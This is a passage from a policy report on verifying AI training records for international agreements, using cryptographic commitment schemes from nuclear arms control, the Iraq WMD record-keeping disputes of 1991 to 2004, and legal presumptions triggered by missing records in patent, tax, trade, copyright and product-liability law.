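Some arms-control researchers have tried to combine baseline declarations with commitments of the kind proposed for training records. Glaser and Philippe (2017) observe in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* that most states are reluctant to make baseline declarations. A full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, for example, would also be a list of targets if talks collapsed.

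*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten 2019) proposes a way for North Korea to commit to its whole list of sites at once and reveal it site by site. A grid covers the country with a point about every mile, 151,200 in all, and each point has its own place in a Merkle tree. For each point, North Korea commits either to a description of the site there or to a statement that there is none. It publishes only the root of the tree. Before an inspection, it reveals the entry for that site. The entry can contain another hash that covers the number of warheads, which North Korea would reveal later.

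This scheme has an entry for every possible location, so it can reveal an omission, which an ordinary Merkle root can't. If the United States suspects a particular valley, it can name the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry without revealing any others. If North Korea omitted a site there, the entry is a false statement that it has already committed to. Philippe and colleagues would respond to a missing site with a special inspection to check whether anything forbidden is going on there, rather than treat the omission itself as proof of a violation.

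Under the proposal, inspectors also supply a random number that North Korea must include in each commitment. The published root establishes the latest date the commitment could have been made, and the random number establishes the earliest, because North Korea can't include the number before receiving it. A Prover could still insert the new number into a declaration based on old or invented data.

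*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea from sites to individual warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever the warhead is moved, inspected or dismantled. With each update, the state supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the change complies with the treaty. The system combines an American and a Russian hash function so that neither side has to rely on the other's standard. The project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

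The passports depend on the accuracy of each state's own inventory database. Perry and Zhukov think the databases would be accurate, because a state with false records could lose track of its own weapons and because satellites might expose the inconsistencies. South Africa's experience partly supports them, since its managers kept good accounts of the enriched uranium they valued but poor ones of the tails. AI developers likewise have reasons to save recent checkpoints but less reason to keep every intermediate file for years, so an agreement could not count on ordinary business practice to preserve the intermediate files.

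An AI agreement could copy the grid directly for data centres. For training runs, each entry could cover one chip for one week instead of a place, and the Prover would commit to a job or to "idle". With 100,000 chips, a year would take 5.2 million entries, and opening one would require about 23 extra hashes. A false "idle" would be a specific lie that a power reading or a network tap might expose. But the Verifier has to know which entry to open. In North Korea, inspectors had satellite pictures of two sites to ask about, whereas the Verifier cannot tell from a suspicious model which chips trained it or when.

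## An arms-control case of missing records: Iraq, 1991 to 2004

The IAEA did not treat a missing record as proof of hidden material in South Africa or North Korea, but several governments came close to doing so with Iraq. Iraq was known to have had chemical and biological weapons. It said it had destroyed them, but it had few records to prove it. This makes Iraq the closest historical test of part (b), and the 2003 invasion allowed investigators to search for the weapons.

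### The duty to declare everything

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It had 15 days to declare their locations, amounts and types, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would supervise their destruction. The ban on buying Iraqi goods would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done all of this. If the Council was unsure, the ban stayed, so in practice Iraq had the burden of persuasion.

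UNSCOM's inspections ended in December 1998 with many questions unanswered. In November 2002, shortly before UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, began work in Iraq, the Council adopted resolution 1441. The Council found Iraq in "material breach", meaning a serious violation of its obligations, and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of all its weapons programmes, as well as any chemical, biological or nuclear work that it called civilian.

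The press release that carries the text, the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), summarises the next rule as making any false statement or omission a further material breach. But the resolution refers to false statements or omissions "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully, so on a literal reading an omission alone was not enough. The United States and Britain alleged both in a later draft resolution published by CBS News. An AI agreement that attached serious consequences to a missing record would need to specify more clearly whether the missing record was enough on its own.

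### Destruction without witnesses

The fullest account of what happened to the weapons is in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-led team that searched the country after the invasion. The group found that Iraqi leaders decided in April 1991 to hide part of the arsenal, expecting the inspections to be brief and ineffective. In late June, Iraqis fired warning shots over nuclear inspectors, who still managed to photograph undeclared equipment for enriching uranium.

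The leadership now feared another war and ordered Mahmud Bilal, a senior weapons scientist, to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. Bilal said this was impossible and was told to use the resources of the air force and the missile force. His teams destroyed most of the weapons in July. They overlooked ten tons of an ingredient for mustard gas, which nobody remembered until a month later and which Iraq never declared.

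Iraq was thus getting rid of banned weapons, as the resolution required, but it broke the rule that international inspectors had to supervise. It also destroyed much of the paperwork. To prove that its files on the nerve agent VX were gone, it later showed inspectors handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy the evidence.

Iraq told UNSCOM about some of the destruction in March 1992, but until July 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme. A month later Hussein Kamal, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents that it said he had kept on his chicken farm, and these showed more research on VX than Iraq had admitted. From then on, inspectors had good reason to doubt Iraq whenever it said that a record no longer existed.

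### Counting what was left

UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated two weeks before the invasion, sorts about 100 open questions into 29 groups. Inspectors had tried to answer them with excavations, interviews and the kind of material balance described for nuclear plants.

Excavation could confirm that Iraq had destroyed something, but it could seldom show how much. Iraq said that it had filled 157 R-400 bombs with biological agents and later destroyed them. By 3 March 2003 its teams had dug up eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments at a firing range. UNMOVIC doubted that these remains would confirm Iraq's account, because the biological and chemical versions had identical base plates and nobody could establish how many R-400s Iraq had made. Iraq had changed its own figure from 1,200 to 1,550.

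Interviews were just as difficult. In *Briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003), by then head of UNMOVIC, welcomed a list of 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. But several of the people his inspectors approached for interviews would talk only with an official present or a tape recorder running. Three who had refused UNMOVIC's terms later accepted them, and Blix found their interviews informative.

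Two gaps in Iraq's chemical weapons accounts may have had different causes. An Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, which Blix said left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Iraq replied that the document left out three airbases whose records had been destroyed in 1991, an explanation UNMOVIC was still reviewing. Iraq also could not account for about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. These were only about 4 per cent of the 13,500 it said it had before the Gulf War, so the cause could have been poor bookkeeping. But UNMOVIC had found that the gas in other shells was still highly pure after more than 12 years, so the missing shells, if they existed, would still work.

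### How 10,000 litres of anthrax came to be presumed

UNMOVIC went furthest on anthrax, where it used the word "presumption". Iraq had declared that it produced 8,445 litres in total. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq's total stock of biological agents at the time of the Gulf War was 7,000 litres larger than declared, and thought the difference was probably anthrax. Equipment at two plants could have made about that much in the first two weeks of 1991. This would have required about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

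UNMOVIC also estimated that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from its main plant, Al Hakam, during the war. Iraq said it had destroyed its remaining stock at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. But staff were already cleaning the plant then to hide its purpose from inspectors, and were unlikely to have brought anthrax back. UNMOVIC concluded that the declared destruction had very probably not happened, so there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

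The evidence supports every step except the last. The evidence counts against Iraq's account of where and when it destroyed the anthrax, but Iraq could have destroyed it somewhere else. UNMOVIC gave Iraq the opportunity to prove that it had.

Rihab Taha, the scientist who had run Al Hakam, later told US interrogators that her staff took anthrax from the plant in April 1991, stored it in a bungalow near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and later that year deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it nearby (Fox News, 2015). The Iraq Survey Group reports that the main reason given for not declaring this was fear of telling regime officials that the material had been left within sight of the palace. According to the Washington Times (2005), Taha's silence in 2003 contributed to the US decision to invade. If her account is true, Iraq's declaration was false, as UNMOVIC suspected, but the anthrax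 she described was gone.

### What the search found

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical munitions. It recovered dozens of old munitions, including a shell, designed to produce the nerve agent sarin, that insurgents had tried to use as a bomb. More broadly, the group concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended.

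These findings are strong but incomplete. The group acknowledged that its account of the destruction depended heavily on Bilal and that it could not physically verify his story, although UN inspectors had confirmed parts of it. Its experts fully examined less than a quarter of 1 per cent of more than 10,000 weapons caches, or about 25. If they had chosen 25 at random and found no chemical weapons, they could have ruled out only that more than about 11 per cent of the caches held them. They concentrated on the most likely sites, so their result is more informative than a random sample would have been, but they did not rule out that a few large caches remained.

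The investigators never determined what had happened to the 550 mustard shells. Most of the officials they questioned said that the shells had burned in an accident, but the former head of Iraq's military industries said that an elite guard unit had kept them. The investigators could not make up for the missing records, even with control of the country and its former officials in custody.

### Did Iraq breach its duty to declare?

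Iraq clearly failed to declare everything it had to. It had concealed an entire biological programme for four years, and omissions continued after that. The Iraq Survey Group found that the intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories for testing poisons between 1991 and 2003. The Group had no evidence that scientists there were producing chemical or biological weapons agents, but failing to declare the laboratories was still a breach, and establishing it did not require presuming a hidden stockpile.

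### Did Iraq still have banned weapons?

Iraq's honest declaration of its Al Samoud 2 missile revealed a real violation. The missile had reached 183 kilometres in tests, and experts convened by UNMOVIC found, from data that Iraq supplied, that it broke the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March 2003. With anthrax, however, Iraq's false declaration concealed the fact that it had got rid of a banned weapon.

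Blix warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion" that the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent existed, though he did not rule it out. Nine days earlier, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had told the Council that the anthrax discrepancy was "evidence, not conjecture". It was evidence, but its strength depended on how likely Iraq was to behave the same way without weapons, as in the Bayesian example.

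US analysts had come to assume that Iraq always deceived inspectors because it was hiding weapons, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). For the late 1990s, there is a simpler explanation than the common postwar one, that Saddam wanted to keep his enemies unsure so that they would be afraid to attack. UNSCOM had begun to investigate how Iraq concealed things, which brought its inspectors close to the security services that protected Saddam, so he had reason to block them whether or not those services were hiding weapons. The journal adds that he thought the United States must already know the true state of his programmes, which would have made proving it seem less urgent.

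This makes silence weaker evidence of guilt, as costly disclosure did in the apple example. A state could likewise refuse access to a data centre because its intelligence agency uses the same servers. Before counting the refusal against the state, an AI agreement could offer it another way to show compliance, such as network taps that send the Verifier only hashes.

### Was the burden fair, and what response did it justify?

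There was a good case for making Iraq prove its claims. It knew what it had produced, it had destroyed the weapons without inspectors present, and it had repeatedly changed its declarations. UNMOVIC held that the "onus is clearly on Iraq", and Blix told the Council that finding the evidence was not the inspectors' task. If Iraq could have ended the inquiry by saying that its files were gone, other states would have learned to destroy theirs. UNMOVIC also listed what Iraq could do about each open issue, partly so that nobody could keep adding new demands.

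By 2003 even a truthful Iraq could not have met some of these demands, so on those points it had no practical way to rebut the presumption against it. UNMOVIC asked for credible evidence that Iraq had made no more than two batches of VX between mid-1988 and the Gulf War, which meant Iraq had to prove a negative without production records. Iraq proposed measuring how much anthrax and how much of the ingredients of VX it had poured into the ground in 1991, but Blix's experts were not very hopeful that anyone could do so. For VX, UNMOVIC noted that even an exact figure for the amount dumped would not show whether Iraq had made a version that could be stored.

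The burden of proof was therefore a fair reason to continue inspections and keep some restrictions, but it did not prove that the missing weapons existed. UNMOVIC sensibly proposed that stronger long-term monitoring might make up for the doubt left by questions nobody could answer.

A breach also did not determine the response. Under resolution 1441, inspectors would report any failure to comply to the Council, which would then meet to consider what to do. The US ambassador said the text contained no "hidden triggers", but that it did not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. Mexico's ambassador said force required the Council's explicit prior authorisation. A week before the invasion, the Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that Council members seemed to agree that Iraq had not cooperated fully but disagreed on whether to continue inspections or go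 to war.

### Separate findings for the record and the limit

One case cannot show how often such presumptions are wrong. Iraq was a defeated state under sanctions and the threat of force, and it had used chemical weapons in war. An AI agreement between rivals of similar strength would start from very different conditions. The missing records were also only part of the argument for war, since governments relied on satellite pictures, defectors and intercepted messages as well. But the inference from missing records to hidden weapons was wrong even though Iraq had once possessed these weapons and lied about them, which made the suspicion better founded than most suspicions about an AI model would be.

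An AI agreement should therefore require two separate findings. In Daley's dispute, the panel would first decide whether the state had kept the record it owed. If it had not, the state could face a fine, extra inspections or closer monitoring of its chips. The panel would then decide whether the run had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and the penalties for breaking the limit would apply only if the panel found that it had. The panel could count the missing record as evidence on this question, but it would have to say what other evidence it relied on and whether an honest state could still have answered the charge.

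The agreement could also copy a safeguard that came too late for Iraq. A letter annexed to resolution 1441, which the Council made binding, barred Iraq from destroying banned material or records unless inspectors were present and had requested it. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a developer from deleting the checkpoints of a large run until the Verifier has checked them or released them in writing.

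## Existing law: presumptions triggered by missing records

National lawmakers have also had to decide how much a missing record should count, usually in disputes where one party knows how it made or priced something and the other cannot find out. Their rules differ in what the accuser must show first and what the accused loses if it has no records.

### When a product does not reveal how it was made

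A patent can cover a method of manufacture instead of the product. Suppose a company patents a cheaper way of making a drug ingredient, and a competitor imports the same ingredient from a factory abroad. If the old and new methods produce identical ingredients, testing the import will not show which method the factory used. The patent holder is in much the same position as an inspector who has only a model's weights.

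Section 295 of US patent law lets a court presume that a product was made by a patented process if two conditions hold. Under the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Presumption* (2021), the court must find a "substantial likelihood" that the process was used, and that the patent holder made a reasonable effort to discover the actual process and failed. Under the full wording in OpenJurist's *35 USC 295*, the party that denies using the patented process must then prove that the product was made another way, so the burden of persuasion shifts to that party.

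Courts have seldom applied the rule, which dates from 1988. IPWatchdog's *Section 295’s Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (2020) found only 47 decisions citing it in the legal database Westlaw, and attributes the low number partly to conditions that take real work to meet. The count does not include importers who settled or changed their process because they feared the presumption, so it may understate the rule's effect.

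In Daley's dispute, a missing record alone would not trigger the presumption under a rule like this. The rival would first have to show that it had tried to learn the true figure and that a run above 10²⁵ FLOP was substantially likely, perhaps using chip purchases and power data. This would limit the presumption to cases where other evidence is already strong, which is where a gap in the records proves most, as the Bayesian example showed. But losing the record harms a developer more than a manufacturer. A wrongly accused manufacturer can often show the court its factory because it still makes the product in the same way, but a developer can't show the court a training run that ended two years ago.

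### Records that must exist by a deadline

US tax law comes closer to a duty to keep contemporaneous records. A company that sells goods to its own foreign subsidiary can shift profit to a low-tax country through the price it sets, so the law requires it to charge the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. Section 6662 of the tax code adds a penalty if the tax authority's corrections for a year exceed $5 million or 10 per cent of the company's gross receipts, whichever is less. The penalty is 20 per cent of the tax underpaid as a result, rising to 40 per cent for corrections above $20 million or 20 per cent of receipts, again whichever is less.

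The company avoids the penalty if it chose and applied its pricing method reasonably, had documents showing this when it filed its tax return, and hands them over within 30 days of a request. An explanation written after the filing date doesn't count. Without the documents, the company also loses the usual defence that it had reasonable cause for its mistake.

Missing documents do not change how much tax the company owes or who bears the burden of proof on that question. Either way, the company has to show in court that the authority's correction is unreasonable. This is close to the two separate findings that the Iraq case suggests for an AI agreement. Suppose a developer planned a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but restarted it after several crashes and ended at 1.1 × 10²⁵. It would have broken the limit, but an estimate committed before the run could protect it from the heaviest penalty.

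The tax deadline is more lenient than a requirement to commit during training. A company files its return months after the year's sales, when it knows its profits and can choose the method that best justifies them. A developer that could write its records any time before releasing a model would have the same advantage.

### A presumption at the border

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which the United States has enforced since June 2022, is much harsher. It covers goods made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, or by companies on an official list. Customs officers presume that forced labour went into these goods and refuse them entry. To rebut the presumption, the importer needs "clear and convincing evidence" that there was no forced labour, a higher standard than courts use in most civil cases. The importer must also have followed the official guidance on tracing its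 suppliers and answered every question from customs.

The presumption of forced labour depends on where the goods came from or who made them, and a missing record matters only when the importer tries to get them released. An importer of cotton shirts may need papers from the farm, the gin, the spinning mill and the sewing factory. If one supplier has lost its papers, the shirts may be kept out even though nobody has found forced labour in that supply chain. The rule is easiest to defend when forced labour is common among the goods it covers and nobody can inspect the factories freely.

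Importers can also argue that the law does not apply because none of the materials came from Xinjiang or a listed company. If Customs agrees, it releases the goods without deciding whether the importer has rebutted the presumption. The number of released shipments is therefore a poor measure of how often importers prove the absence of forced labour, or of how many honest importers fail to do so.

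### The French bill on AI training

In April 2026, the French Senate unanimously passed a bill that would have courts presume, in some lawsuits, that an AI provider had used a copyrighted work. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would require the copyright owner to have an indication that the provider plausibly used the work. The indication could come from how the provider developed or deployed its system, or from the system's output. The presumption would then hold unless there was proof to the contrary. It would also apply to lawsuits already under way when the law takes effect.

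The bill has not become law. A committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, approved it without changes in June, then adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day, according to Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026), the far-right National Rally tried to slow the bill with further amendments, as President Macron's party had done before. The debate time then ran out, and the Assembly did not vote (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

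Supporters argue that authors cannot enforce their rights while training data stays secret. EU law requires AI providers to publish a summary of their data, but for scraped websites the official template asks only for the 10 per cent of domains from which the provider took the most content. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a list would not show a novelist whether a copy of her book on a minor site was used. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026) presents the presumption as a second-best substitute for full transparency. Maurel, who steered the bill through the committee and supports it, expects the presumption to push providers to document their sources and buy licences before anyone sues.

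The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on bills, found no constitutional obstacle to the bill. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) stresses that courts would presume only use, not infringement. A provider could admit using a book and still win if the EU's copyright exception for data mining applied. An AI agreement could likewise let a panel presume that an undeclared run took place but still require evidence of its size.

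It is less clear which burden would move. The bill's wording suggests that a provider would lose unless it could prove that it had not used the work. But the Conseil d'État expects the judge to weigh all the evidence without placing the burden absolutely on either side. It also notes that a single indication could be enough, such as a chatbot's answer, a scientific article or a document that emerged in a foreign lawsuit.

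### Does the bill demand an impossible proof?

Alexandre Rudoni of the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader argues in *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026) that no provider could prove it had not used a particular work. He also objects that resemblance between a work and a chatbot's output would trigger the presumption, since works of the same genre or period often resemble each other. The text the Senate passed does not contain the phrase about resemblance that he quotes, but Maurel's report lists resemblance as a possible trigger, so his objection has some basis.

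Maurel replies that keeping track of data is the developer's responsibility, as it is for companies in other industries. This is a reasonable answer for future models. Before a training run, a developer could sort the hashes of its training documents and commit to the list with a Merkle root. It could later show that a file was not on the list by revealing the two neighbouring entries between which the file's hash would have fallen. But another edition of a book has a different hash, so the developer would also need to search the text itself. The proof would also work only if the list was complete.

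The objection is much stronger for older models. A developer that trained a model in 2022 may not have kept such a list and had no notice that a court would expect it. Because the bill applies to pending lawsuits, it could penalise that developer. An AI agreement could avoid this by applying its presumption only to training runs that begin after the record-keeping duty takes effect.

Rudoni also asks why France needs a presumption if, as the Conseil d'État suggests, a court could appoint an expert to examine the training data. The copyright owner can already request an expert, but the presumption would matter when the expert finds no usable records. Under the ordinary rule, the copyright owner would then probably lose, so a provider could benefit from not keeping records.

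Some politicians wanted a narrower trigger. Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC6*, proposed three conditions, all of which the copyright owner would have to meet:

- the work resembles training data that the provider declared or that someone can identify;
- the system can reproduce characteristic parts of the work;
- the provider has no documentation showing that it excluded the work from training.

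This version is closest to part (b), with the safeguard that a missing record would never be enough by itself. The committee rejected it, along with Bothorel's *Amendement N°AC9* (2026), which would have exempted providers that met the EU's transparency duties. That exemption would have rewarded record-keeping, but the duties are so light that a provider could have met them without being able to say whether it had used a given book. Thevenot's *Amendement N° 2* (2026) proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications instead of one.

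In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a provider's lack of full transparency to be enough, in certain conditions, to create a rebuttable presumption that the provider had used the relevant works. The resolution, which Maurel's report quotes, is not binding.

Much of the public argument comes from parties with money at stake. The writers' association SGDL (2026) supports the bill, while Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the French AI company Mistral and the trade body Afnum oppose it. Technology companies warned that some models might leave France, but *Les Français privés de certaines IA* (Boero, 2026) points out that they gave no example. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study funded by Meta, lists a rebuttable presumption of use among the major barriers to training data. Its headline estimate of €942 billion in extra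 European output by 2035 comes from comparing the present rules with a duty to obtain permission in advance, so it does not measure the cost of a presumption.

### Refusing to hand over evidence

Under the EU's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, a refusal to disclose evidence triggers a presumption against the defendant. The law applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. It covers people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data, so neither a copyright owner nor a state that suspects an oversized training run could use it.

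A person who brings a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company rebuts the presumption. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

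Suppose a household robot injures its owner, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the test logs for its AI model. If the manufacturer has the logs and withholds them, it faces the presumption. If it never kept any, it is less clear whether the presumption applies, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. The directive partly closes this gap with another presumption for products that don't meet mandatory safety requirements, and its preamble gives the example of a product without a legally required logging function. So here too, the effect of a missing record depends on whether some other rule required the company to make it.

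### Proving a clean lineage

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, want US courts to apply a presumption to models trained on the output of other models. In their scenario, a company trains one model on copyrighted books, filters its output to remove obvious copying, and uses the result to train a second model. After a few such rounds, an author may find no recognisable passages, although the books contributed to the final model's abilities. Their proposal has three stages:

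1. A court has already ruled that the training of the first model infringed copyright.
2. The person suing offers initial evidence that the later model is "principally derived" from the first one. Starting from its weights, merging with it or relying heavily on its output would all qualify.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.

The presumption would move only the burden of production, but Mukherjee and Chang want courts to move the burden of persuasion too. They cite section 295 as a precedent because training a model is as hidden from outsiders as an industrial process, and the developer controls the records. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had rebuilt the model from clean data or removed the first model's influence. It could also prove an independent origin with what they call a "Provenance Packet",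 containing licences, hashed lists of the training data and a chart showing which checkpoint came from which.

To protect trade secrets, only outside lawyers and experts would see these files at first. If the files did not settle the matter, a neutral expert could test the model and report the conclusions without revealing the weights.

This proposal covers undeclared earlier models, which the simpler commitment schemes do not address. Its main weakness is the second stage, because an author may lack even initial evidence that one model came from another if the developer keeps its data secret. Mukherjee and Chang hope that transparency laws and court-ordered disclosure will supply that evidence.

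US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence only if the company had a duty to preserve it, and that duty often begins only when the company should expect a lawsuit. A company can therefore plan from the start to create no useful records. This is a strong argument for part (a), because a duty that begins with the training run removes that option. The hashes in the packet would also have to date from the training run, not from the start of the lawsuit.

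Critics may say that the rule would discourage innovation and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Mukherjee and Chang answer that it would apply only after a court has found infringement, and that standard certificates for clean data could lower the cost. Their research received funding from Singapore's Ministry of Education, and Mukherjee works for a private company, Avyayam Holdings. No court has adopted the proposal.

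### When there is nothing to presume from

A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows how the facts can remain unclear without a presumption. The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the chatbot Gemini. It alleged that Google had systematically copied its articles for training, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, called the Hungarian court's questions to the Court of Justice "factually murky".

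*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Gemini's models had been trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions. A chatbot can look up a web page while composing an answer, so a summary of an article is good evidence that the chatbot consulted it but weak evidence that the article was in the training data. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule.

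The French bill might have helped Like Company, since a chatbot's output can trigger the bill's presumption. But the bill refers only to "use", so a court could easily presume use in training when the output shows only use in an answer. A similar risk would arise under an AI agreement with evidence that a data centre was busy, so the agreement should specify exactly what the panel may presume.

### What changes between states

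These domestic rules work because someone can enforce them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US lawsuit over pirated books, disclosure before trial gave the judge detailed evidence about the company's training data. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion followed the judge's ruling. The plaintiffs got this evidence without a presumption about training, because a US court can order a company to produce its records and punish it if it refuses.

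The International Court of Justice has no such power over states. It can hear a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. It may ask a state for documents, but its statute provides only that it take "formal note" of a refusal.

The International Court of Justice's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), shows how cautiously it treats missing evidence. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory. The court held that Albania's exclusive control of the area did not shift the burden of proof, but it allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, provided this left no room for reasonable doubt. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines, partly because it had kept a close watch on the strait. When Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the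 court drew no conclusion against it.

A state that wanted part (b) therefore could not rely on general international law for it. Both parties would have to accept, in the agreement itself, the presumption, the standard of proof and a panel to apply them. Without an agreed panel, each state would judge its own accusation. Even with a panel, the losing state could ignore the ruling or leave the agreement.

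The forced-labour law suggests a way to enforce the rule without a court. The United States doesn't need documents from a factory in Xinjiang to keep the factory's goods out, because it controls its own border. Similarly, a state could make its deliveries of advanced chips to another state depend on complete training records. This would work only while the other state needed those chips, and it would do little to stop a model already in use, since the weights can be sent abroad over the internet.

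Secrets are also harder to protect between states. A US judge can restrict a company's training records to a few lawyers and experts and punish anyone who leaks them. A state that showed its weights to a rival's experts would have no such protection. As in Iraq's case, a state's refusal to show them would therefore be weaker evidence than a company's defiance of a court order, unless the agreement offered a safer check, such as the sealed computers in Cankaya's design.

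## Draft AI agreements: what they require and what happens when records are missing

States that want a presumption against undocumented models have to write it into their agreement, and they can build on at least one complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya also works. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The articles require detailed reports on training. None creates a presumption of violation when a record is missing, though a few rules on related matters come close.

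### Reporting before a run starts

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and does not restrict those below 10²². The state must report any run in between to a new Coalition Technical Body before training starts, even if a private company will do the work. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. The Technical Body's staff can examine the data under supervision, with a log of their access. If they don't get enough access, the Technical Body may refuse the run. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site must also approve the run in writing.

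Once training has begun, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, including the final model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Developers can adjust their plans by making small changes from a set the Technical Body has approved in advance, and they report each change when they make it.

Refusing a run is a much smaller step than presuming a violation. When the Technical Body refuses a run, the developer hasn't trained anything yet, so the refusal doesn't accuse it of anything. In Shavit's comparison with financial audits, by contrast, refusing the checks itself indicates guilt for something already done.

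Because developers would report in advance, the Technical Body would have its own record of the report and the approval, and that record would survive a disk failure at the developer's data centre. Checkpoints are more vulnerable because Scher and colleagues don't specify how long developers must keep them and don't require hashes. If the Technical Body asks for an early checkpoint a year later, the developer may have lost it or may hand over a substitute.

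Both figures in Daley's dispute are above the draft's limit, so suppose they were ten times smaller. The state would then claim 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and its rival would suspect 3 × 10²⁴. Even by its own figure, the state would have needed permission. If it had none, it broke the reporting rule, and a panel could find this without knowing the exact size of the run. The state could avoid that finding only by showing that the run used less than 10²² FLOP, took place before the agreement began, or was a kind of work the Technical Body had exempted.

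### Rules that resolve doubt against the owner

Article II of the draft contains a presumption about intent. If AI development violates the limits in Article IV and the Technical Body didn't authorise it, the parties must assume that its aim was superintelligence. This stops a violator from arguing that it had a harmless purpose, but somebody has to establish the violation first, so the presumption doesn't help to show that a training run was too large.

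Article IV contains both the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and the reporting duty, and it is unclear whether "limits" covers both. An unreported run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would trigger the assumption about intent only if "limits" includes the reporting duty. The missing report would then be enough, which is close to part (b). The difference matters because Article XII allows states to act against work aimed at superintelligence when they have "credible evidence" of it, including through cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The draft provides no way to rebut the assumption.

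The hardware rules are stricter. A broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body has arranged certification of its destruction. If the Technical Body can't be confident that a group of chips is doing only permitted work, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Neither rule requires a finding that the owner did anything wrong. The IAEA similarly found that it could not verify North Korea's declaration, but under these rules a practical consequence follows at once. However, switching off chips does nothing about a model that somebody has already trained.

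### Commitments that reveal nothing

One of Cankaya's example rules, which would require developers to commit all checkpoints and their training data to an independent body, is closer to part (a). The developer would at first submit only hashes, without revealing the files, whereas Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read the data before training. The two duties would work well together, because an advance report would show that the developer had declared the run, and the hashes would make later changes to its files detectable.

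Cankaya attaches no penalty to a missing commitment. Another example rule would allow developers to use only models on an approved list, even internally. A model without records would presumably stay off that list, so nobody would have to determine how the developer had trained it. Keeping the model off the list may be the mildest consequence that still gives developers a reason to keep records, but it would not deter a state that uses its model in secret.

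*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines more broadly how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". The Safe AI Forum published the paper, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, on 24 November 2026. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The zero-knowledge proofs in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would presumably count as proof-based. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing involving public authorities and industry.

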